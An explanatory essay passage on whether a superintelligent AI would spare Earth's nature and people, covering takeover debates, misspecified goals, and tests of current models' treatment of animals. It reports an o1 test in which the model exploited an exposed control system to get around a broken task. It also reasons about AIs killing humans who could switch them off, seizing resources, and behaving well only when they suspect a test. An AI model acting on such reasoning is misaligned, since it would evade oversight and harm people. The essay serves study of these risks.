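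Their condition about launch heat looks possible to meet. Suppose a large rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes. This releases about 5 × 10⁸ joules for each kilogram it lifts, or 2 × 10¹⁰ joules for each kilowatt of computing. A kilowatt of computing gives off that much heat in about eight months, so a data centre that ran for five years would keep far more heat off the Earth than its launch released. The estimate leaves out the energy used to build the satellite and the rocket's other pollution.

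Moving all of today's data centres into orbit would still mean lifting about 2.2 million tonnes, which would take about 22,000 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. The mines and factories that made the satellites would also stay on the ground, at least at first.

Whether companies or machines choose to build in orbit will depend partly on how well the law protects land. The designers of the 16-megawatt satellite list avoiding permit delays and opposition from environmental groups among the advantages of orbit. If nobody were left to refuse a permit, this reason to build in orbit instead of on land would disappear.

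## Whether a powerful AI would spare Earth

Even a superintelligence that wanted nearly all of the Sun's energy might leave Earth its sunlight, because Earth receives so little of that energy. Some enthusiasts for fast AI progress go further and say AI will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large.

Earth's share is easy to work out. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πr², where r is its radius:

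share = πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)²

(6.37 × 10⁶ m ÷ 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. The argument is that an AI that cared about life even slightly would accept that loss.

### A small price does not supply a motive

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the enthusiasts in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024). Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and he argued that a superintelligence would not spare that light just because the share is so small. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is $77. He could easily send a stranger that much, but he has no reason to. Yudkowsky writes that whether Arnault would send the money depends almost entirely on whether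 he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune.

Readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. Proportionally, that is more than a million times what an AI would have to give up from its income for Earth, so anyone who predicted that he would give something away was right. But donors choose their own causes, and an equally generous AI could give only to projects unrelated to forests or people.

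The comparison with a stranger is also imperfect because Earth already receives sunlight. Many people who ignore a request for money would still refuse to rob the person asking. An AI might draw the same distinction, but only if its goals gave it a reason to.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why any AI would want all the sunlight. He points to a test that required OpenAI's o1 model to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep training AI to be this persistent because it is more profitable. In his view, if OpenAI built an AI that went off to live in the woods with one small solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and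 build another.

The test is weak evidence about whether a powerful AI would leave Earth its sunlight, because finding an unexpected way to finish a small task is different from wanting ever more resources. His point about replacement is stronger because a single very ambitious AI might be enough, as in the earlier example of 50 AIs.

### Costs that the sunlight figure leaves out

Leaving a gap in the solar collectors for sunlight to reach Earth would not be enough to keep the planet habitable, because the collectors would also give off waste heat. If collectors inside Earth's orbit radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from them as it now gets from the Sun. Together with the sunlight coming through the gap, this would roughly double the energy reaching Earth and warm the surface by more than 50 °C, even before climate feedbacks. An AI that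 wanted to keep the forests alive would also have to point its radiators away from Earth.

Earth's materials are worth more to an AI than its sunlight. Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets, roughly five million times its share of the Sun's light. The AI would also start on Earth, so Earth's metals and silicon would be the nearest. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun is only eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which makes Earth's material look unimportant in the long run. But the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, and an AI would need a large industry before it could extract anything from it. The first mines and factories would probably be on Earth, where they could displace forests.

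An AI could also burn living things for energy. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, recalls in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as the same area receives from sunlight in a day. A perfect solar collector would match that in about ten days, so the fuel would matter only to an AI that needed energy very quickly.

Delay could be a bigger loss to the AI than any of these. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt thinks an AI that planned to use resources across the universe for billions of years would lose well under one billionth of everything it could eventually have.

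An impatient AI would lose much more by waiting. If it discounted the future at 10% a year, a month's delay would reduce the value of its plans by about 0.8%, which is eight million times one billionth. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of the reward might come too late for them.

Competition would also increase what an AI gives up by sparing Earth. If several AIs were racing to expand, one that slowed down to protect the oceans could lose its share of resources to the others. Over many generations, AIs that sacrificed nothing to protect nature might come to dominate. An AI could avoid this by competing as hard as the rest and protecting nature later, but by then there might be no forests left to save. The AIs could also agree to slow down together.

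### Saving people without saving nature

Greenblatt separates three things that an AI might do for people, and only one of them protects the biosphere:

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's rough estimate of the cost | What could happen to nature |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably under one billionth of its resources | Much of it survives |
| People in shelters | Less than preserving Earth | The AI could boil the oceans |
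| People as computer copies of their brains | Perhaps one trillionth | The AI could use the whole planet |

Yudkowsky's figures show why saving people would take less energy than saving nature. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food in the usual way would take far more. An AI with only a weak preference for keeping people alive might build them a shelter with artificial light and use the rest of the planet for something else.

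Whether a faint wish to spare Earth is enough depends on how the AI values its resources. Suppose every watt is worth one point to it, however many it already has. Earth's sunlight is then worth 1.7 × 10¹⁷ points, and the AI will leave the gap only if it values a living Earth more than that. Having two billion times as much energy elsewhere doesn't change this.

Now suppose that each doubling of its energy is worth the same to the AI, so that value rises with the logarithm:

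cost of the gap = −ln(1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

value of a doubling = ln 2 = 0.69

This AI would spare Earth if it valued a living planet more than about 1/1,500,000,000 as much as doubling its energy supply. The argument that Earth receives only a small share of the available energy therefore works for this AI, but not for the one that values every watt equally.

Greenblatt has told critics that by caring he means being willing to set aside a small share for others, however rich one becomes. Most people would not kill an alien species to gain one more galaxy, even if they could do a great deal with it. He thinks AIs could plausibly have this attitude, though nothing guarantees it.

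### Slight kindness

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has given one of the best-known arguments for expecting some kindness from a powerful AI. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, and he thinks they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures, even though evolution did not select for kindness to cows or fish. AI companies train their systems on human writing and reward them for behaving considerately, so Christiano finds it strange to be confident that an AI would not spend even a trillionth of its resources this way.

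He still thinks an AI takeover would be dangerous for people. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he puts the chance that it would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%.

The human example is less reassuring for wildlife. People have created national parks, but wild land mammals together still weigh only a small fraction of what they once did. If an AI treated nature as people have, it might preserve some forests and clear many others. A millionth of its resources would still be thousands of times what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight, but the AI would have to choose to use them for Earth.

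Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online resource for their book, that caring a little rarely means caring in the right way. An AI might develop something like a drive for conservation and still change what it conserved. They point out that even keen conservationists might, if they had the power, remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony. They also imagine an AI that gives all life forms almost equal weight and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

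Christiano's answer to this, for people, is that someone who tries to help another creature and finds that it strongly objects will usually try something else. But a meadow cannot object, and most of its animals cannot do so in a way that an AI would have to understand as an objection to its plans. An AI that wished nature well would have to decide for itself whether to keep the parasites, and people would disagree about that for the same reasons they would disagree about removing wolves.

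### Bargains with people and with other civilisations

An AI could also spare Earth in exchange for something. The law of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. In Yudkowsky's example, the country of Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns. Alone, Freedonia would need 26 hours of work to make 30 of each, and Sylvania would need 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for some of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

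However, this assumes that Freedonia cannot take over Sylvania's land and use it more productively. Yudkowsky points out that the law of comparative advantage did not save horses when cars replaced them, because a horse's work could be worth less than its hay. Similarly, Earth's sunlight might be worth more to an AI than anything people could offer in exchange.

People who expect trade reply that taking the land would have drawbacks for an AI. Humans would fight back, and other AIs might stop trusting an AI that killed its makers. The material in human bodies is also too small a gain to justify starting a war. These are reasonable arguments for sparing people, but they don't extend to forests, which cannot fight back. A bargain would protect a forest only if people made its survival a condition and the AI kept its promise after they had lost the power to enforce it.

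Some of the bargains Greenblatt considers are with other civilisations. The AI might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. It might also take part in "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each help the other because they predict that the other will do the same. For example, humans who stayed in control in some other part of reality might use some of their resources for the AI's goals if they expected it to spare humans here.

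Such trades would spare Earth only if the partners cared about the particular life here. A reader who commented on the notes thought aliens would have to be sad about the loss of humans in particular, and unwilling to accept a trillion happy beings somewhere else as a substitute. He put the chance that an AI would care even slightly, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 85%. Aliens who wanted to save Earth's wildlife might also be satisfied with a complete set of genomes, which an AI could store after clearing the forests.

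### Information and the fear of a test

An AI's wish to study ecosystems, discussed earlier, could also lead it to spare them, but this reason could weaken as it learned more. One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI that decides simulations would serve its research better than a real Earth and use far fewer resources. The AI would first have to record enough of the living world to simulate it, so the danger to nature might begin once that record was complete.

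An AI might also suspect that its whole situation was a test. AI developers already put their systems in invented situations to see how they behave, and a superintelligence might not be sure that it had really taken over the world. If p is the chance that someone is testing it, and it would lose everything by failing, it should spare Earth when:

p > cost of sparing Earth as a share of its resources

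If sparing Earth meant giving up only the sunlight that falls on it, a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI was being tested by someone who wanted a living Earth would be enough to justify it. But the AI could also imagine testers who would reward it for using every watt efficiently, or who cared only whether it kept people alive. To act on the suspicion, it would need some reason to think that testers who wanted a living Earth were more likely than testers who wanted the opposite. It could also postpone the decision until it had better evidence. The AI would give up little by waiting if it only had to leave a gap in solar collectors it had not built yet, but more if it needed the land for its first factories.

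A related suggestion is that sparing humanity would show other AIs that this one could be trusted. That might be a reason to spare people if the AI had made them promises or owed them its existence. Sparing a coral reef would be a weaker signal, because no one can make an agreement with a reef.

*epistle to the successor* is an open letter to a future AI, intended for AI training data. It appeals to what an advanced AI might see as its own interests, asking it to spare humanity and not to endanger the ecological conditions that humans need. An AI that accepted only this request could still let much wildlife disappear, if people could live without it.

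### Could nature survive if people did not?

One of the two main reasons to think that an AI might kill everyone and leave nature alone is that people, unlike forests, could switch it off or build a rival AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks why an AI would leave such "clever antagonists" behind.

This difference would matter most if the AI was not very powerful. Owen Cotton-Barratt has suggested that an AI might be able to reliably take control only by killing everyone. A more powerful AI might not need to kill anyone. The weaker AI might release a virus that infected only humans, which would leave most wild species unharmed.

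A forest can't threaten an AI, so the AI has no reason to attack it in self-defence. But the AI also loses nothing by clearing the forest later, when it wants the land. People can threaten an AI, which gives it reasons to kill them but also reasons to treat them better, since they can resist, bargain or offer to help.

Cotton-Barratt's other reason is that conservation might be a fairly simple goal for an AI to pick up from human data, since many people value wild places and write about protecting them. If training left an AI with a distorted version of human values, some concern for nature might survive, and sparing Earth would mean giving up only a tiny part of what the AI could expect to own. But conservation is less simple than it sounds, because an AI could pursue it by preserving wild forests, running a large zoo or freezing seeds, with very different results for nature.

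One objection is that an AI that cared about nature would probably care about people too. Human writing is about people more than anything else, and many people who want to protect forests also object to killing people. Cotton-Barratt accepts that an AI with some concern for conservation would probably spare humans. For nature to survive without people, the AI would have to keep its concern for nature but lose its concern for people, or want to save both but decide that people were too dangerous.

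### The odds people have given

In 2024, AISafety.info's article on whether nature would survive led to a disagreement about the odds. The person who posted it said its claim applied only if AI killed every human, and put nature's chance of surviving in that case at less than 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt put it at about 1%, partly because he was unsure of his own reasoning, and he was not confident that the lower figure was too small.

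He gave nature a much better chance, "tens of percentage points", if AI wiped out most humans. In most of the cases he had in mind, the AI kept a small number of people alive. Here are these estimates beside the ones about people:

| Whose estimate | If this happened | Chance that | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI took over | billions of people would die | nearer 50% than 99% |
| Greenblatt | AI took over | every human would die | about 25% |
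| The article's poster | AI killed every human | nature would survive | under 0.1% |
| Cotton-Barratt | AI killed every human | nature would survive | about 1% |
| Cotton-Barratt | AI killed most humans | nature would survive | tens of percentage points |

Cotton-Barratt's two figures are consistent because one covers all futures in which AI kills most or all people, while the other covers only those in which it kills everyone. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI kills most or all people in 1,000 futures. In 250 of them it kills everyone, and nature survives in 1% of those, or about three. In the other 750 some people survive, and nature survives in 300 of those. Nature therefore survives in about 303 of the 1,000 futures, or 30%.

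All five estimates are personal judgements. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, and no model of one has a record of correct predictions. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. His definition of extinction includes copying people's brains into computers against their will, so his 25% is not for exactly the event Cotton-Barratt was discussing. Multiplying their numbers would therefore give a false impression of precision. The tenfold gap between 0.1% and 1% also makes the disagreement look larger than it was, since both people thought nature would almost certainly be lost if AI killed everyone.

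Cotton-Barratt's figures imply that nature would have a much better chance in futures where some people survived, though the survivors need not be the cause. An AI that cared enough to leave some people alive might also care enough to leave them a living planet.

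## An AI built to protect nature

An AI would be more likely to look after nature if its makers gave it that goal. They would first have to define "looking after nature" precisely enough for a machine to act on, and leaving something out could be disastrous.

### Russell's ocean

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a powerful AI to reverse the rise in ocean acidity caused by absorbed carbon dioxide. The AI invents a catalyst that makes seawater react with the air very quickly, and the sea returns to its old acidity. But the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

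The AI in this story does exactly what people asked. Chemists measure acidity by pH, which has fallen from about 8.2 to 8.1 in surface seawater since industry began. Suppose the AI's makers score each plan like this:

score = −|pH after ten years − 8.2|

Spreading crushed alkaline rock might close half the gap in ten years, for a score of −0.05. The catalyst closes the whole gap and scores 0, so the AI chooses it. The formula does not include oxygen, so losing oxygen does not lower the AI's score. The makers could add a penalty for lost oxygen, but the AI's next plan might kill the plankton instead. The makers would have to think of every such harm in advance.

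The details of the story are doubtful. With a quarter of the oxygen gone, air at sea level would hold about as much oxygen as air at 2,400 metres does now. Millions of people live in Mexico City, which is only slightly lower, so Russell would need a larger loss to suffocate everyone. The reaction would also be wasteful, using roughly 600 molecules of oxygen for every molecule of carbon dioxide that people have added to the sea. But his point about the missing penalty does not depend on the chemistry.

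Russell's remedy is an AI that is unsure what people want and so has a reason to ask before it acts. Such an AI would probably ask about the oxygen. It would do less to protect a deep-sea snail that nobody would miss, because it would learn what matters from people.

### Three goals taken literally

Conservationists often try to save as many species as possible, reduce human impact, or restore a place to an earlier state. These aims are reasonable for people who also have other aims, but an AI that pursued any of them literally could do things no conservationist wants.

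An AI with the goal of keeping as many species as possible might need very little land. If Earth has about 8 million species of animals and plants and each gets one hectare, they need 80,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Austria. Elephants need far more than a hectare, but most species are insects, and many of those could live on less. The AI could keep every species in such a park and cover everything else with machines. It could also increase the number of species by splitting one kind of beetle among a thousand greenhouses until the groups could no longer interbreed. It would protect the guinea worm, a parasite that people have nearly eradicated, as carefully as the blue whale.

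Humans are one species, and IPBES estimates that they threaten about a million others. An AI built to preserve as many species as possible could remove nearly everyone and keep a few thousand people as a breeding population without reducing the number of species.

An AI told to minimise human impact would have an even more direct reason to remove people, since their impact falls to zero when their population does. The goal also counts helpful actions as harm, such as a ranger clearing rats from an island of seabirds or a Japanese farmer flooding a paddy where frogs breed. Unless the makers count the AI's own impact as human, it could cover a rainforest with solar panels and still fully meet its goal. If they do count it, the AI should switch itself off once people are gone, which would leave nobody to look after the chemical tanks.

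The effects of restoring nature to a past state would depend largely on the date chosen. About 800 million people were alive in 1750, a tenth of today's number, so a complete return to that year would mean removing nine people out of ten. The AI would also have to keep nature from changing on its own, for example by killing birds that had spread to a new island without human help.

Restoring only one feature of the past can be dangerous too. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, reports an example that Russell gave on BBC radio. People tell an AI to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and it decides the easiest way is to get rid of them. If they forbid it to kill anyone, it might persuade them to have fewer children until nobody is left.

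Killing everyone would not be enough, because much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries. The concentration is now about 430 parts per million, compared with 280 before industry, and each part per million is about 7.8 billion tonnes. The AI would have to remove:

(430 − 280) × 7.8 billion = about 1.2 trillion tonnes

If the AI removed 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, it would finish in about 12 years without people. If people kept emitting 40 billion tonnes a year, it would need about 20 years, ignoring what the sea and forests absorb or release. An AI that could wait the extra eight years would have no need to kill anyone, but one ordered to finish as fast as possible would still have a reason to do so.

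Combining the three goals would rule out some bad plans. Keeping every species in one small park, for example, would do nothing to restore the rest of the planet. But removing people helps with all three goals, so combining them would not protect people unless the AI's makers added human survival as a separate requirement.

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) describes a test that asks AI agents how to save all non-human life "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". It predicts that some current agents could propose removing or sharply restricting humanity. This prediction is part of the study's design, not a result, and the question invites extreme answers. An agent that describes such a plan when asked has not adopted it as a goal.

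### Proposals for developers

Few developers have tried to include nature in an AI's goals. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021), Andrea Owe and Seth Baum found no attention to non-humans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, or in 40 of 45 projects to build AI with human-like general abilities.

Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, think this is mostly an oversight. They want environmental ethicists to work with computer scientists to choose which principles to build into AI, and they want developers to ask when a new system is worth the energy it takes to train. They also suggest checking AI for bias against non-humans, since it learns from human language, which often puts people first. As an example of misplaced attention, they point out that ethicists have written a lot about whom a self-driving car should hit in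 a rare emergency, but much less about whether such cars will increase traffic.

Baum and Owe also question the common aim of aligning AI with human values, because it may leave out everything else, but they admit that alternatives may be hard to implement. They list animals, species, ecosystems and landscapes as things philosophers have considered valuable for their own sake. They don't say which of these an AI should protect or what it should do when they conflict. For example, feral goats on an island may be eating the last plants of a rare species. A developer would have to settle that conflict before writing a goal.

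Two more recent papers make similar requests. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks developers to weigh human prosperity against the welfare of animals and the conservation of ecosystems. *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026) adds other species, ecosystems and future generations to the groups that AI should serve.

The best-developed proposal concerns how people build and use AI rather than the goals inside it. Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, define Earth alignment as developing and using AI to promote a stable planet "for the benefit of humankind". They set three criteria for AI that is strongly aligned:

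- It speeds up the move to sustainable production and consumption, or at least does not obstruct it.
- It gives people fair access to AI tools for sustainability and does not concentrate power.
- It supports social trust and gives people reliable information.

Gaffney and colleagues include the last two because they think divided societies are bad at making long-term decisions. They ask governments to consider classing AI as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" if it could foreseeably threaten the stability of the planet, and to make companies report their environmental impact. They also say companies should include Earth alignment in their risk assessments, keep AI's growth from hindering absolute cuts in their footprint, and ask whether a business that depends on advertising is compatible with lower consumption.

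The principle is hard to apply without numbers. Gaffney and colleagues name AI-assisted oil extraction as a danger, so the deal between Microsoft and Exxon Mobil described earlier would count against Microsoft. They describe a spectrum from strong alignment to strong misalignment, but don't explain where a company that helps both oil firms and wind farms would fall on it. Gaffney's organisation, the Exponential Roadmap Initiative, says that AI must be compatible with halving emissions every decade, or cutting them by about 6.7% a year, a target the original article does not include.

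Gaffney and colleagues say that Earth alignment "specifically values the state of the biosphere", but their definition refers only to benefits for people. That definition gives little guidance on how to treat a species that people do not need, or on what a superintelligence should do if people were gone.

### An AI in charge of environmental policy

Suppose developers had written a good goal. Some people would still want to give the AI power over governments, because countries that share an atmosphere have the same problem as skippers who share a fishery. Imagine 100 countries that can each spend $1 billion on cutting pollution. Each country's spending brings $3 billion in benefits, shared equally among all 100:

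- A country that acts alone pays $1 billion and gets back $30 million.
- If every country acts, each pays $1 billion and gets back $3 billion.

An AI with authority over all 100 countries could make each one pay, which would leave each $2 billion better off. It could also monitor every chimney and fishing boat, and it would not have to win the next election.

The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls a state of this kind a "Green Leviathan". The name comes from *Leviathan* (1651), in which Thomas Hobbes argues that people should accept a powerful ruler to escape a war of all against all. In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, Coeckelbergh (2021) asks whether AI can save the planet and whether people would have to give up their political freedom for it. He rejects the authoritarian answer. Inquirer's *AI development must be guided by global unity and ethics* reports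 that he thinks AI can help with climate change but calls letting it run governments "very dangerous". He worries more about people using AI to dominate others than about AI seizing power.

In his research project, described in the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change*, Coeckelbergh examines two ways AI could change people's behaviour. It could enforce bans, which stop people from doing what they want. Or it could nudge them, steering their choices without forbidding anything, for example by making renewable electricity the default. Nudges may still undermine people's ability to decide for themselves, especially if an AI knows each person well enough to choose the nudge most likely to work.

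Rule by a Green Leviathan may also be illegitimate. On a common democratic view, people bound by a law are entitled to a say in making it, even if someone else could have written a better one. A defender could answer that democracies already bind animals and future generations, who have no vote. That is a good reason to appoint someone to represent them, but it only weakly supports taking the vote away from everyone else.

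Elections and courts also help people correct mistakes. If the AI in Russell's ocean example had needed permission for each step, someone measuring the oxygen could have stopped it in time, but perhaps nobody could have stopped it if it had ruled the world.

Countries have sometimes solved such problems without a common ruler. They agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they stopped most commercial whaling. Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to cut because they come from nearly every industry. As a compromise, elected governments could set a limit, an AI could monitor compliance, and courts could hear appeals. This would keep voters in charge, but countries would still have to agree on the limit, and they might set it too high.

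### What current models say about nature

Current AI systems give some idea of the values a more powerful AI might start with. Many language models express somewhat greener attitudes than people do.

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models 17 questions from a German government survey that 2,552 people answered in 2024. The questions cover feelings about the environment, such as anger over missed climate targets, and opinions, such as whether growth has natural limits. On both scales, 19 models scored higher than the average German and four scored lower. The difference was modest, since 22 of the 31 scored within one standard deviation of the average, a range that covers about two-thirds of people.

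The answers also changed with the user. Kunkel and colleagues told three of the models that the user was, for example, a chief financial officer or worked for an environmental group. The answers moved by an average of 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on scales from 0 to 10. A model may therefore give greener answers to an environmentalist than to the owner of a coal mine.

The models favour people over animals strongly in some tests and weakly in others. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 models respond to speciesism, or discrimination based on species, using 1,003 statements such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models identified 86% of the statements as speciesist but rated only 34% as morally wrong. They rated 49% of the statements about fur as wrong, compared with 28% of those about meat, which is similar to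 attitudes in Western societies. Whether 34% is too low depends on one's moral view of practices such as wearing leather.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked seven models questions that psychologists had asked people. In a scenario with two sinking boats, the models nearly always chose to save one human over 100 dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than adults or children did. But when a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities needed the same medicine, the models had no preference, while people preferred the human. The models may be giving more weight to intelligence than to species, which would do little to protect most wildlife and nothing to protect forests.

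Some developers address non-human life in published guidelines. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives a long, unranked list of values to weigh, including the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. The list covers an individual elephant more clearly than a species or a coral reef.

### What they do when nature is in the way

Answers to a questionnaire do not show how a model will act while doing another task. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph et al., 2026) tested ten models by having them book outings for users who said nothing about animal welfare. In Seville, for example, a model could choose a bullfight, a flamenco show or a tour of the cathedral. Across the 13 situations, a model picking at random would avoid options that exploit animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 64.7%, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2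 did worst, at 19%.

The test cannot establish that the models disregard animals as much as these scores suggest. The researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so a model could score below 65% just by giving users what they asked for. When the instructions said that the travel company cared about people, animals and places, the scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models could take animals into account, but most did so much less without that statement.

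A second experiment put a price on sparing an animal. For Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, nine models drove tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal was in the way, a model could drive over it for free or swerve, usually for two units of fuel. The tractors had enough fuel to bring in the harvest without hitting anything. The instructions said that the crew's score would depend on crops, teamwork and morality, without saying what counted as moral. The researchers then removed the part about morality. For the eight models with comparable results, the share of encounters in which they drove over the animal was:

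| Model | With the moral instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models avoided almost every rock, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most crops while killing only three animals, which shows that sparing animals did not require a smaller harvest. But the models might behave differently with a real tractor, because this was a game and many of them described it as one.

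All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all nine leaning the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.4%. They also killed wild boars more often than pigs, possibly because a pig is worth money to a farmer. In the text tests by Jotautaitė and colleagues, however, models readily continued sentences about killing farm animals but usually refused when the animal was a dog, cat or dolphin. Those animals differ from opossums and boars, but the contrast suggests that what an AI writes may not predict how it would treat wildlife.

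When the researchers said that the score would include the treatment of animals, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over fewer than 1% of them. This is the closest any of these tests came to giving an AI the goal of protecting animals. A general instruction to act morally was easier to override. Four short notes on how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%. An AI that manages a forest or a fishery would have far more than four operating notes, so a general instruction might do little for the animals there.

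## Whether nature without people would still have value

An AI could go on obeying an instruction to protect nature after everyone who gave it had died. Whether its work would still do any good depends on what nature is worth when nobody is left to use or enjoy it. Philosophers' answers mostly fall under four theories of value:

- Anthropocentrism: only humans matter for their own sake. A living Earth without them would be worth no more than Mars.
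- Sentientism: all and only beings that can feel matter for their own sake. An Earth without people would have whatever value there is in its animals' lives, but a planet of ferns and bacteria would have none.
- Biocentrism: every living thing matters for its own sake, so each fern and each bacterium would add something.
- Ecocentrism: species and ecosystems matter for their own sake. A forest would have value as a whole, beyond any value in its separate trees and birds.

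First Things' *Yearning for Human Extinction* (2007) gives a blunt anthropocentric reply to someone who expects life to recover over the millions of years after we disappear. It argues that no creature in that world could appreciate its beauty, and that animals would be born, eat, mate and die in a "pointless and meaningless existence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) describes a weaker form of anthropocentrism, which allows other things some intrinsic value but gives humans so much more that their interests nearly always win. On that view, a living Earth would keep a little value after people had gone.

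Sentientists think that all beings that can feel have moral standing, not only humans. In *The Environment*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer argues that if human experiences have value, at least some animals' experiences must too. Joel Feinberg argued that only things with interests can have moral standing, and sentientists add that a tree has no interests, because it cannot want anything or suffer.

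Biocentrists and ecocentrists both value plants but can disagree about which ones to save. *Paul Taylor*, a set of course notes on the philosopher, describes his biocentrism as egalitarian, with equal worth for every organism, including humans. If a gardener could save a thousand common dandelions or the last ten orchids of a species, equal worth would favour the dandelions, while an ecocentrist would save the orchids. The American forester Aldo Leopold, whose writing inspired many ecocentrists, thought an act was right when it tended to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". Not all biocentrists are egalitarians. *On Behalf of Biocentric Individualism* defends the claim that all living things have at least some value, which allows a person to be worth far more than a dandelion.

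### Routley's last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) imagined the last person alive after the collapse of the world system. Before he dies, he kills every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly.

Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, reconstructs the argument. Routley aimed it at a principle that he thought lay at the core of Western ethics:

1. People may do whatever they wish, as long as they do not harm others and are unlikely to do themselves irreparable harm.
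2. The last man harms no other person, makes no animal suffer and does not harm himself.
3. The principle therefore permits what he does.
4. But what he does is wrong.
5. The principle is therefore false.

According to McShane, in *Environmental Ethics*, early environmental ethicists argued that we can explain what is wrong in such cases only if nature has value independent of humans and their interests. Many took this to mean that at least part of nature has intrinsic value. Lamb points out that Routley's original argument does not need this step and shows at most that the old principle permits too much.

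Routley also considered a revised rule forbidding acts that would harm other people if any were present. Burning a forest would then be wrong because it would harm anyone who lived beside it. Routley was not satisfied with this rule, and it would not protect a deep-sea snail that nobody would miss.

Changing what the man destroys shows how the four theories differ. A strong anthropocentrist objects to none of it, because no people are left to harm. A sentientist objects if the animals would otherwise have had good lives, since even a painless death takes those lives away. If the animals are already gone and only trees and moss remain, a biocentrist still objects but a sentientist does not. If the man fells half the trees and every species survives, an ecocentrist has less reason to object than a biocentrist, who values each tree.

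Seventy years before Routley, the philosopher G. E. Moore posed a similar case with no people in it. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist, and rational to help create it. He was answering Henry Sidgwick, who had written that no one would think it rational to produce natural beauty that no human could ever contemplate.

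Lamb reports that Moore later changed his mind. By 1912 he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling, which would mean that a beautiful planet without any animals had no value of its own. Even in 1903 he had thought that the value of unseen beauty was negligible compared with the value of enjoying beauty.

People's reactions to the last man are also weak evidence. Altshuler says in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature* that many of his students see nothing wrong in most versions of the case. Those who object may still be thinking of future generations, even though the case has none. Or they may object on grounds of taste. Most people would dislike it if the last man defaced Picasso's *Guernica*, but few would conclude that a painting has moral standing.

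### A fault in the man

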